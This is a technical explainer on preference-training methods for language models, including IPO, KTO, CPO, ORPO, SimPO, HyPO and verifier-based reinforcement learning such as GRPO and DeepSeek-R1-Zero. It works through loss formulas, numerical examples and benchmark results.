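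Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that both methods maximise, the log-odds of winning a comparison. Raising a reply's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. IPO maximises the probability of winning instead, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ. For each pair, this leads to the squared loss

IPO loss = (log-ratio of chosen reply − log-ratio of rejected reply − 1/(2τ))²

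At τ = 0.1, the target for the gap between log-ratios is 5. The gap in the worked example is 3, so the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4, compared with 25 at the start of training. If the gap grew to 7, the loss would be 4 again and training would narrow it, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

The evidence in the original paper comes from very small problems without a language model. In one of them, reply 4 beat each of the other three replies 75% of the time. Reply 1 won 99% of the time against reply 2 but usually lost to the others. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured reply 4, while DPO favoured reply 1 because of its high win rate against reply 2.

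A policy can reach IPO's target and still prefer the rejected reply. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a strong initial bias in the reference can survive training. If the reference's log-probability for the rejected reply is 6 higher than for the chosen one, and the target is to raise the chosen reply by 5 relative to the rejected one, a policy that meets the target has zero loss but still makes the rejected reply 2.7 times as probable. A similar mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the probabilities that govern generation was one motive for SimPO, which has no reference policy.

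### KTO: single replies marked good or bad

DPO and IPO both need pairs, which are scarcer and more expensive than simple approval or disapproval of one reply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for that simpler kind of label. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. With the default settings, the loss is

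- for a good reply: 1 − σ(β × (log-ratio − z))
- for a bad reply: 1 − σ(β × (z − log-ratio))

The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Measuring it properly would require new samples, so the software estimates it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch. If z is 0 and β is 0.1, the loss in the worked example falls from 0.5 to 0.475 for the chosen reply and to 0.450 for the rejected reply.

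DPO gives the greatest weight to pairs that the policy misranks badly. KTO's curve flattens at both ends, so a "good" reply to which the policy assigns an extremely low probability has almost no influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this helps when the label is wrong but may cause underfitting when the label is correct and the example is hard to learn.

KTO and DPO were compared on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, with each preference pair split into one good and one bad example for KTO. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better on the Llama models, where DPO's replies became much longer and often rambled. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

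The largest gain was in arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.0% on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. When KTO used only one reply from each pair, the model still scored 50.0%. These results come from a single model after one pass over one dataset, and other benchmarks in the same test showed smaller differences.

KTO also worked on very unbalanced data. The team discarded 90% of the good examples for Llama 7B and gave the rest about 13 times as much weight as the bad ones. The model still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs. *MR-Align* (2025) later built on KTO to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

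### When both replies become less probable

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the log-ratios in the worked example were −1 and −4 instead of +1 and −2, the gap would still be 3 and the loss still 0.554, but the chosen reply would be only 37% as probable as it was under the reference. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen replies' log-probability during otherwise successful training *likelihood displacement*. Several groups had observed it earlier.

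A pair such as "2+2=4" and "2+2=5" shows how this can happen. The replies begin with the same tokens, whose log-probabilities cancel in the margin, so the loss depends only on the last token. Suppose the policy initially gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.2. Training could reduce these to 0.3 and 0.02. The ratio would rise from 3 to 15, even though the probability of the correct answer had halved. The remaining 0.48 of probability would move to tokens other than "4" and "5".

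Pal and colleagues had suggested that pairs of replies with few differences in wording cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this on ordinary preference data and found that the number of edits between two replies predicted displacement poorly. The similarity of the network's internal representations of the replies predicted it better.

Their simplest experiments used one prompt and one-word replies. The team trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a response to a statement. The probability of "No" instead fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Each token has an output vector, and a DPO step makes tokens more likely if their vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, and subtracting one vector from the other removes much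 of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement, and may even favour "Yes".

Displacement can be harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were variants such as "yes". Since DPO has improved many general-purpose models, Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction following.

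In an experiment meant to make models refuse more unsafe requests, DPO made them refuse fewer. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not, with refusals preferred. The models were already fairly cautious, so both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. Lowering the probability of one refusal had also lowered the probability of the other, and compliant replies took their place.

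A common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen reply:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen reply | x)

The coefficient α sets the strength of the new term, which rises whenever the chosen reply becomes less probable. The chosen reply's log-probability is −13 in the worked example and −15 in the displaced version, where the log-ratios are −1 and −4. The DPO loss is the same in both, but the new term is 2α higher in the displaced version.

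Adding the SFT term to the loss prevented the fall in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates without it by training on only the 5% of pairs whose replies had the least similar representations. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

The SFT term also assumes that the chosen reply is worth imitating, although it may only be the better of two poor ones. Viano and colleagues argue that in that case it makes sense for both to become less probable. They suggest also recording how much better the chosen reply is, for example from a judge model's ratings, and adding this to the loss. Two of their variants had higher win rates than DPO and IPO on average across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

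### When training a reward model works better

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when a network cannot represent the ideal solution. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
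| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Reward-model training, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

Training a limited policy against a good reward model can still find the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may be a different policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes this fit as a compromise that weights each pair by how often labellers compared it. If the policy cannot fit every preference, changing the mix of comparisons can therefore change the result, even if the preferences stay the same.

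DPO has a further disadvantage when data is limited, because it has to express preferences through the probability of every token, while a reward model only has to score finished replies. Suppose labellers' only preference is for replies that end with a question. A reward model can learn this from the ending alone. The ideal policy must adjust the probability of each earlier token according to how likely the reference policy is to end with a question after that token.

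Shi and colleagues quantify the difference in an artificial two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, and DPO's in proportion to d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. The reward model achieves this rate only with a fitting method that selects a small set of relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training does not do explicitly.

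Small experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward, were consistent with the theory. When the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, training with the true reward beat online DPO, a version of DPO that learns from newly sampled pairs. When the whole policy was trainable but the reward model was weak, online DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

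## Removing the reference policy: ORPO, SimPO and related methods

DPO needs no reward model, but its loss still compares the policy with a frozen reference policy. Reference-free methods compute the loss from the policy's probabilities alone, which saves some memory and time. They also address a mismatch between training and generation. DPO scores a reply by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference, but the model generates replies according to the probabilities themselves.

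This mismatch occurs in the worked example, where DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered although the rejected reply is still more probable per token.

### CPO: total log-probability and an SFT term

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) takes DPO's loss and replaces the reference with a uniform policy, which gives every reply the same probability. The reference terms for the two replies are then equal and cancel. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, add an SFT term to keep the policy close to the chosen replies:

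CPO loss = −log σ(β × [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)]) − log π(chosen)

In the worked example, the chosen reply's total log-probability is 9 higher than the rejected reply's. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.9 and the first term of CPO's loss is 0.34. DPO's loss on the same pair is 0.554, because DPO subtracts the lead of 6 that the chosen reply already had under the reference policy. CPO counts the whole lead of 9, even though the chosen reply has it only because it is shorter.

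Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with a theorem. If DPO's reference were an ideal policy that wrote replies like the chosen ones, DPO's loss plus a constant would be at most the first term of CPO's loss. Minimising that term therefore limits DPO's loss. The assumption is unusual, since DPO's reference is normally the model that developers want to improve.

The team designed CPO for machine translation, where human translations are not always the best available. For about 2,000 sentences in each of ten translation directions, they collected a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from their own 13-billion-parameter model, ALMA. Two automatic quality models scored all three. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen reply and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

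On translations out of English, the original ALMA had an average score of 82.7 under one quality model. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen translations lowered this to 82.4 and DPO to 82.1, while CPO raised it to 85.7, above GPT-4's 83.8. CPO's gain on translations into English was smaller, from 81.5 to 82.4. Because the same quality models were used to select the training pairs, the team also asked four bilingual people to rate 400 Chinese-to-English translations. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6.

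This does not show that DPO's reference was the problem, because CPO did worse without its SFT term, and adding the same term to DPO improved DPO significantly. Rejected translations also worked better when they were near misses than when they had obvious mistakes. When the team replaced them with copies of the chosen translations with words deleted and swapped, the score for translation out of English was only 83.1.

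### ORPO: an odds ratio and no separate SFT stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivated the method in *ORPO* by fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen replies from a dialogue dataset, which made the rejected replies more probable as well. This happens because replies to the same prompt have a lot in common, and the SFT loss has no term that makes the rejected one less likely.

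ORPO adds such a term. It first converts a reply's average log-probability into a typical token probability p, and then into odds:

p(y) = exp(log π(y | x) / number of tokens)

odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

ORPO loss = −log p(chosen) − λ log σ(log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])

In the worked example, p is 0.273 for the chosen reply and 0.333 for the rejected one, so the odds are 0.37 and 0.50. The logarithm of their ratio is −0.29, which makes the odds-ratio term 0.85, compared with 0.69 if the odds were equal. The SFT term is 1.30, so with λ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total loss is 1.38. Like CPO, ORPO has an SFT term and no reference policy, but ORPO also corrects for length, as *RainbowPO* (2024) notes.

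Hong and colleagues use odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected reply too strongly in a model that is still learning to answer questions. Suppose p is 0.8 for the chosen reply and 0.5 for the rejected one. The log-odds ratio is 1.39, but the log-probability ratio is only 0.47. To raise the log-probability ratio to 1.39, training would have to push the rejected reply's p down to 0.2. The two measures are much closer at low probabilities. In the worked example, they are −0.29 and −0.20.

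Mistral 7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, won 11.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr-β, which started from the same base model but had separate SFT and DPO stages, won 11.0%. The difference is well within the margin of error, so ORPO's advantage here was its simpler procedure.

Some of the paper's larger gains over DPO came against weak baselines. With the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, ORPO had a win rate of 6.4% and DPO 0.8%, and the DPO version of Llama 2 7B produced outputs that the team could not evaluate. In tests on smaller models, a reward model scored ORPO's dialogue replies higher than DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion.

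Skipping the SFT stage may also reduce quality. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) got better results from ORPO when they started with a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, scores a reply by its average log-probability per token. It also requires the chosen reply to lead by a target margin γ:

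SimPO loss = −log σ(β × [average for chosen − average for rejected] − γ)

With β at 2 and γ at 1, the expression inside σ in the worked example is 2 × (−1.30 + 1.10) − 1 = −1.4, and the loss is 1.62. The gradient has a factor of 0.80, compared with 0.43 for DPO, so under SimPO this pair still needs much correction. The loss would fall to 0.69 if the chosen reply's average log-probability were γ/β = 0.5 higher than the rejected reply's, which would make its typical token probability about 1.65 times as high.

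| Method | Quantity compared | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Counts the pair as correctly ordered? | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | Log-ratio to the reference | +1 | −2 | Yes | 0.55 |
| CPO (β = 0.1) | Total log-probability | −13 | −22 | Yes | 0.34 |
| ORPO | Odds | 0.37 | 0.50 | No | 0.85 |
| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | Average log-probability | −1.30 | −1.10 | No | 1.62 |

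The losses are on different scales, so their sizes do not rank the methods.

Meng and colleagues chose the average because it approximates the measure that guides generation. The match is loose because software that samples one token at a time never compares complete replies. The policy in the worked example would generate the exact chosen reply about 8,100 (e⁹) times as often as the rejected one, even though the rejected one has the higher average.

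### SimPO against DPO in four setups

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two setups. In the "Base" setup, they fine-tuned the base model on public example conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback preference pairs, whose replies came from other models. In the "Instruct" setup, they started from the developer's chat model. It wrote five replies to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. These pairs are on-policy only in the looser sense, because the chat model wrote the replies once, before training. Meng and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters separately for each method.

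The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in per cent:

| Setup | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 14.7 / 7.0 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
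| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 28.5 / 25.8 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO scored higher than DPO in all eight comparisons, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The smallest difference, on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct, is within the margin of error. CPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setup but had the highest Arena-Hard score on Mistral-Instruct, 22.6%. Its replies were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard does not penalise length.

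Better preference labels helped more than switching from DPO to SimPO. Relabelling the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. With the new labels, the two methods tied at 47.5% when win rates were not corrected for length.

These comparisons all rely on a judge model, and layout may have influenced its verdicts. When asked how to tell whether someone is genuinely interested in a conversation, the DPO model listed six numbered signs, while the SimPO model grouped its advice in bullet points under three headings. Meng and colleagues consider the SimPO reply better structured, although some users would find that much formatting excessive in a chat.

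### Where the improvement came from

To separate the effects of SimPO's two design choices, Meng and colleagues removed each from SimPO and added each to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with totals instead of averages | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
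| DPO with averages | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens contributed most to SimPO's results, and without it SimPO produced long, repetitive text. On Mistral-Base, DPO with the same averaging came within half a point of SimPO even though it kept the reference model, so nearly all of SimPO's advantage over standard DPO in that setup came from averaging. The chosen and rejected replies differed greatly in length in the UltraFeedback pairs used for Mistral-Base, but were similar in length in the Mistral-Instruct pairs, where averaging made DPO worse.

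Adding the target margin to DPO did not help, probably because DPO already has a different margin for each pair. DPO's loss equals CPO's preference term with a margin of β times the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected replies. In the worked example this margin is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and subtracting it from CPO's 0.9 gives DPO's 0.3.

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's success to removing a mismatch between DPO's reward and the policy's probabilities. After DPO training, the chosen reply had a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. Even among pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, almost half were in the wrong order by average log-probability. SimPO uses average log-probability as the basis of its reward, so the two always give the same order.

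However, ordering more pairs correctly does not reliably improve the replies. As Meng and colleagues increased γ, SimPO ordered more unseen pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern when they reduced β in DPO. As β fell from 0.01 to 0.005, the share of unseen pairs in which a Mistral 7B policy gave the chosen reply the higher probability rose from 61% to 70%, but the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 16.3% to 12.4%.

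### Losses in mathematics

Preference training often made models worse at arithmetic word problems. Meng and colleagues report these GSM8K scores, in per cent:

| Setup | Before preference training | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 33.1 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
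| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

SimPO lost about 15 points on Llama-3-Base and 18 on Llama-3-Instruct. DPO lost slightly more than SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, so having a reference policy did not protect this skill. ORPO and CPO, which both have an SFT term, mostly preserved it. But an SFT term doesn't always prevent losses, since RRHF, an older method, also has one and reduced Mistral-Base's score to 4.8%.

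Meng and colleagues added the SFT term to SimPO when training Llama-3-Instruct with the better preference labels. The score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, losing almost half of SimPO's improvement in chat.

One possible cause is likelihood displacement, which SimPO's loss permits, as DPO's does. In mathematics the chosen reply is often the correct answer, so lowering its probability directly hurts accuracy.

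Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, propose a loss that reduces this problem without an SFT term. It uses the same typical token probability p as ORPO:

SimPER loss = p(rejected) − p(chosen)

The loss in the worked example is 0.333 − 0.273 = 0.06. Training pushes each reply's average log-probability in proportion to that reply's p. If the rejected reply's p falls from 0.33 to 0.05, the push against it shrinks in proportion. SimPO gives both replies equal weight, so it can keep pushing down a rejected reply that is already very unlikely.

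With SimPER, Llama-3-Base scored 51.0% on GSM8K and Llama-3-Instruct 68.6%, neither noticeably below its starting score. SimPER also had higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates than SimPO in all four setups, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. The comparison table seems to contain a copying error, since it gives DPO and SimPO identical scores on several benchmarks for Mistral-Instruct, but the gains on Llama 3 are too large for such an error to explain. SimPER's loss has no β or γ to tune, although developers must still choose a learning rate.

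### How much the change saves

In the Llama-3-Base setup, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard version of DPO and used about 10% less memory per GPU. The memory figure is close to the 11% that the 16-byte rule predicts.

The time figure is also close to what one would expect. Hong and colleagues point out that removing the reference halves the number of forward passes (runs of the network over a text) from four per pair to two. However, the policy also needs a backward pass to compute its gradients, and this takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The reference therefore accounts for only about a quarter of DPO's computation on each reply.

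As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, the memory saving disappears if developers using DPO compute and store the reference model's log-probabilities beforehand. Each reply must still pass through the reference model once, so the time saving remains for a single pass over the data. It shrinks when developers reuse the stored values for further passes or for runs with other settings.

Tuning SimPO can use up the rest of the time it saves. The best γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four setups, and with the better labels Meng and colleagues used a β of 10 and a γ of 3. Two SimPO runs with different margins take about 1.6 times as long as one DPO run, although DPO's β needs tuning too. ORPO can save more because it may replace a training stage.

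The research teams released several of their models, including ALMA-R (trained with CPO), two Mistral-ORPO models, and SimPO versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The SimPO version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between chatbots, compared with 36th for the original. In September 2024 it ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters, and its GSM8K score was no lower than the original's.

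### What takes the place of the KL penalty

DPO's reference keeps the policy near a model that already writes fluent text. With a uniform reference, that protection disappears. Liu and colleagues prove that CPO's preference term alone corresponds to maximising

reward + β × entropy

where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over replies. This discourages the policy from becoming too certain, but does nothing to keep it near sensible text.

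Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with this term alone, without an SFT term or a correction for length. The resulting model's replies were twice as long as the DPO model's and more than three times as long as the starting model's. It scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.3% for DPO. Training had greatly changed the probability of the token that ends a reply, but had not made it differ much between chosen and rejected replies.

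Meng and colleagues caution that without a reference, a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates. CPO and ORPO rely on their SFT terms to prevent such failures. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues cite a low learning rate, preference data covering many kinds of task, and language models' general tendency to learn from new data without forgetting much. In their measurements, SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small.

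The learning rate was important. After users complained that the released Llama 3 models had become worse at other tasks, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-Instruct with lower learning rates. The table also includes MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The GSM8K scores differ from those above because they come from a version of the test without worked examples in the prompt.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
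|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Halving the highest learning rate preserved almost all of the mathematics score and still gave two-thirds of the improvement in chat. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen the highest rate, which did the most damage to mathematics. With Gemma 2, the learning rate made little difference to chat or mathematics scores, and Meng and colleagues do not know why.

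### The case for keeping a reference

Some comparisons may have underestimated DPO by setting β too high, which kept the model too close to its reference. Liu and colleagues varied β while training two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. Mistral 7B's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.0% at the common setting of 0.1 to 16.3% at 0.01. An ORPO model had scored 14.7% under comparable conditions, so DPO scored below ORPO at the common setting and above it at the lower one.

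Setting β only slightly below its best value did harm. Mistral's score had dropped sharply by β = 0.005, and the other model, Tülu 2 7B, produced degenerate text at that value. With a small β, DPO made a few tokens about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference policy. The probability of the token that ends a reply fell most, which made replies longer. DPO penalises movement away from the reference over the reply as a whole, which does not prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens.

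The reference does not have to be a copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues replaced it with stronger chat models and retuned β:

| Policy | Score before DPO | Own copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

A stronger reference helped when it was related to the policy. Mistral 7B did best with another Mistral model, and Tülu 2, which descends from Llama 2, did best with a Llama model. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar architecture or training data makes two models compatible, but they have no way to measure this in advance. Two policies and two alternative references are too few to establish a rule.

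### HyPO: using the reference on some pairs

Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), described in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ignores the reference only where the reference gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the chosen one. It starts from DPO's comparison, which takes the chosen reply's log-probability minus the rejected reply's under the policy and compares it with the same difference under the reference.

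Suppose the lead is −3 under the reference and −1 under the policy. The policy still gives the rejected reply a higher probability, but it has improved by 2. With β at 1, DPO's gradient factor has already fallen to σ(−2) = 0.12, so training on this pair has almost stopped. Yuan and colleagues call this *premature satisfaction*. HyPO replaces any negative lead under the reference with zero:

HyPO loss = −log σ(β × [policy's lead − max(0, reference's lead)])

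The factor for this pair is then σ(1) = 0.73, and training continues to correct the order. When the reference already favours the chosen reply, HyPO is identical to DPO.

HyPO changes nothing in the running example, because the chosen reply's total log-probability under the reference policy is already 6 higher than the rejected reply's. Because HyPO compares totals, it does not correct a pair that is in the wrong order only when log-probabilities are averaged per token.

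Many pairs qualify, since the rejected reply had the higher total log-probability in about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs even when the reference was a SimPO-trained model. With everything else equal, a Llama 3 8B policy trained with HyPO won 55.9% of comparisons against one trained with DPO, and the two training runs took almost the same time.

The paper's main results come from combining this change with a SimPO-trained reference and a fixed extra margin. HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.7% with Llama-3-Base and 49.5% with Llama-3-Instruct, compared with 30.7% and 46.0% for SimPO and 24.3% and 40.9% for DPO. The full method averaged 41.0% across the length-controlled and raw win rates of both models. Without the two additions it averaged 36.8%, about the same as SimPO's 36.5% and well above DPO's 32.1%. Ignoring the reference on the pairs it gets wrong was therefore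 about as effective as removing it altogether. The largest further gain came from a better reference, which requires a separate training run.

HyPO depends on accurate labels. If a labeller has chosen the worse reply and the reference correctly favours the better one, DPO's training on that pair weakens early, while HyPO keeps pushing the policy towards the worse reply.

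## Training against a verifier: mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes a cycle of sampling several answers to many questions, adjusting the policy towards the correct ones, and going back to the same questions.

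### One training step

Developers first need problems that have checkable answers and suit the policy's current ability. The French company Mistral began with about 699,000 mathematics problems for its reasoning model, according to *Magistral* (2025). It removed proofs, multi-part questions and other problems that a program could not check reliably, leaving 501,000. It then had a model attempt each problem 16 times and discarded those the model never solved or solved too easily, leaving 38,000. Filtering with a weak model alone would have removed many hard but solvable problems, so Mistral used one only to pick a provisional training set. It trained a second model on that set and used it to grade the whole collection again.

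The policy then writes a group of replies to each problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes training steps with 16 replies to each of 32 problems.

Next, the verifier checks each reply. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add up all the prime numbers below 20, and a reply earns a reward of 1 if its final answer, in a marked box, is 77. For code, the verifier runs the program on inputs with known outputs. Mistral's verifier gave 0 to a reply in the wrong format, 0.1 to a reply in the right format with a wrong answer, and 1.0 to a reply in the right format with a correct answer. A program had to pass 20 tests, each within 4 seconds.

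Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns these rewards into advantages without a value model:

advantage of a reply = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight replies are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct reply gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong reply gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one reply were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a correct reply is reinforced more strongly when correct replies are rarer.

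If all eight replies are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal. This is why Mistral filtered so heavily by difficulty. At a success rate of 25%, only about 10% of groups of eight are all correct or all wrong, compared with 92% at a success rate of 1% and 66% at 95%.

Finally, the software updates the policy. Every token in a reply receives that reply's advantage A, and GRPO maximises the average of

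min(ρₜ × A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL estimate

over the tokens in each reply and then over the replies in the group. The first part is PPO's clipped objective. The KL penalty has moved from the reward into the loss, and DeepSeek estimates it as

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

This estimate is never negative. It is 0.37 for a log-ratio of +1 and 4.39 for a log-ratio of −2, whereas PPO's penalty raised the reward in the second case. DeepSeek also argues that a penalty inside the reward adds up over the tokens, which can discourage long replies.

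GRPO's baseline is almost the same as that of RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others. The methods differ because GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. In the group of eight, RLOO would give each correct reply 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each wrong reply 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. GRPO's values before the division are 0.75 and −0.25, each 7/8 of RLOO's.

### Tülu 3: a verifier in place of the reward model

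The Allen Institute for AI named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. That name fits arithmetic, which has a single right answer, better than code, where many programs can pass the same tests. Earlier methods, such as STaR in 2022, had also trained models on the correctness of their answers. Lambert thinks Tulu 3's main advance was doing this while preserving the model's general performance.

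Tülu 3 kept the older procedure's PPO, value model and KL penalty and changed only the reward, replacing the reward model's score with 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best results still came from initialising the value model with a reward model's weights. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and from instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. The policy had already been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

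| Benchmark | 8B, before RLVR | 8B, after | 70B, before RLVR | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains were modest and mostly limited to the skills the verifiers covered. They may also be slightly overstated, since the team chose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier and lowered accuracy on GSM8K.

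### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning without examples

DeepSeek used RLVR on a much larger scale, and with R1-Zero it skipped supervised fine-tuning. Training began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward weighted correctness and format equally and did not assess the reasoning. DeepSeek suspected that human-written solutions would restrict what the policy tried, partly because people usually leave out the steps where they check their work or change their minds.

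Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 replies raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy went from about 55% to 90%. Replies grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

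DeepSeek says this growth in self-correction emerged from the reward alone. The word "wait" became far more common after about step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the limit on reply length at step 8,200 and reports that accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

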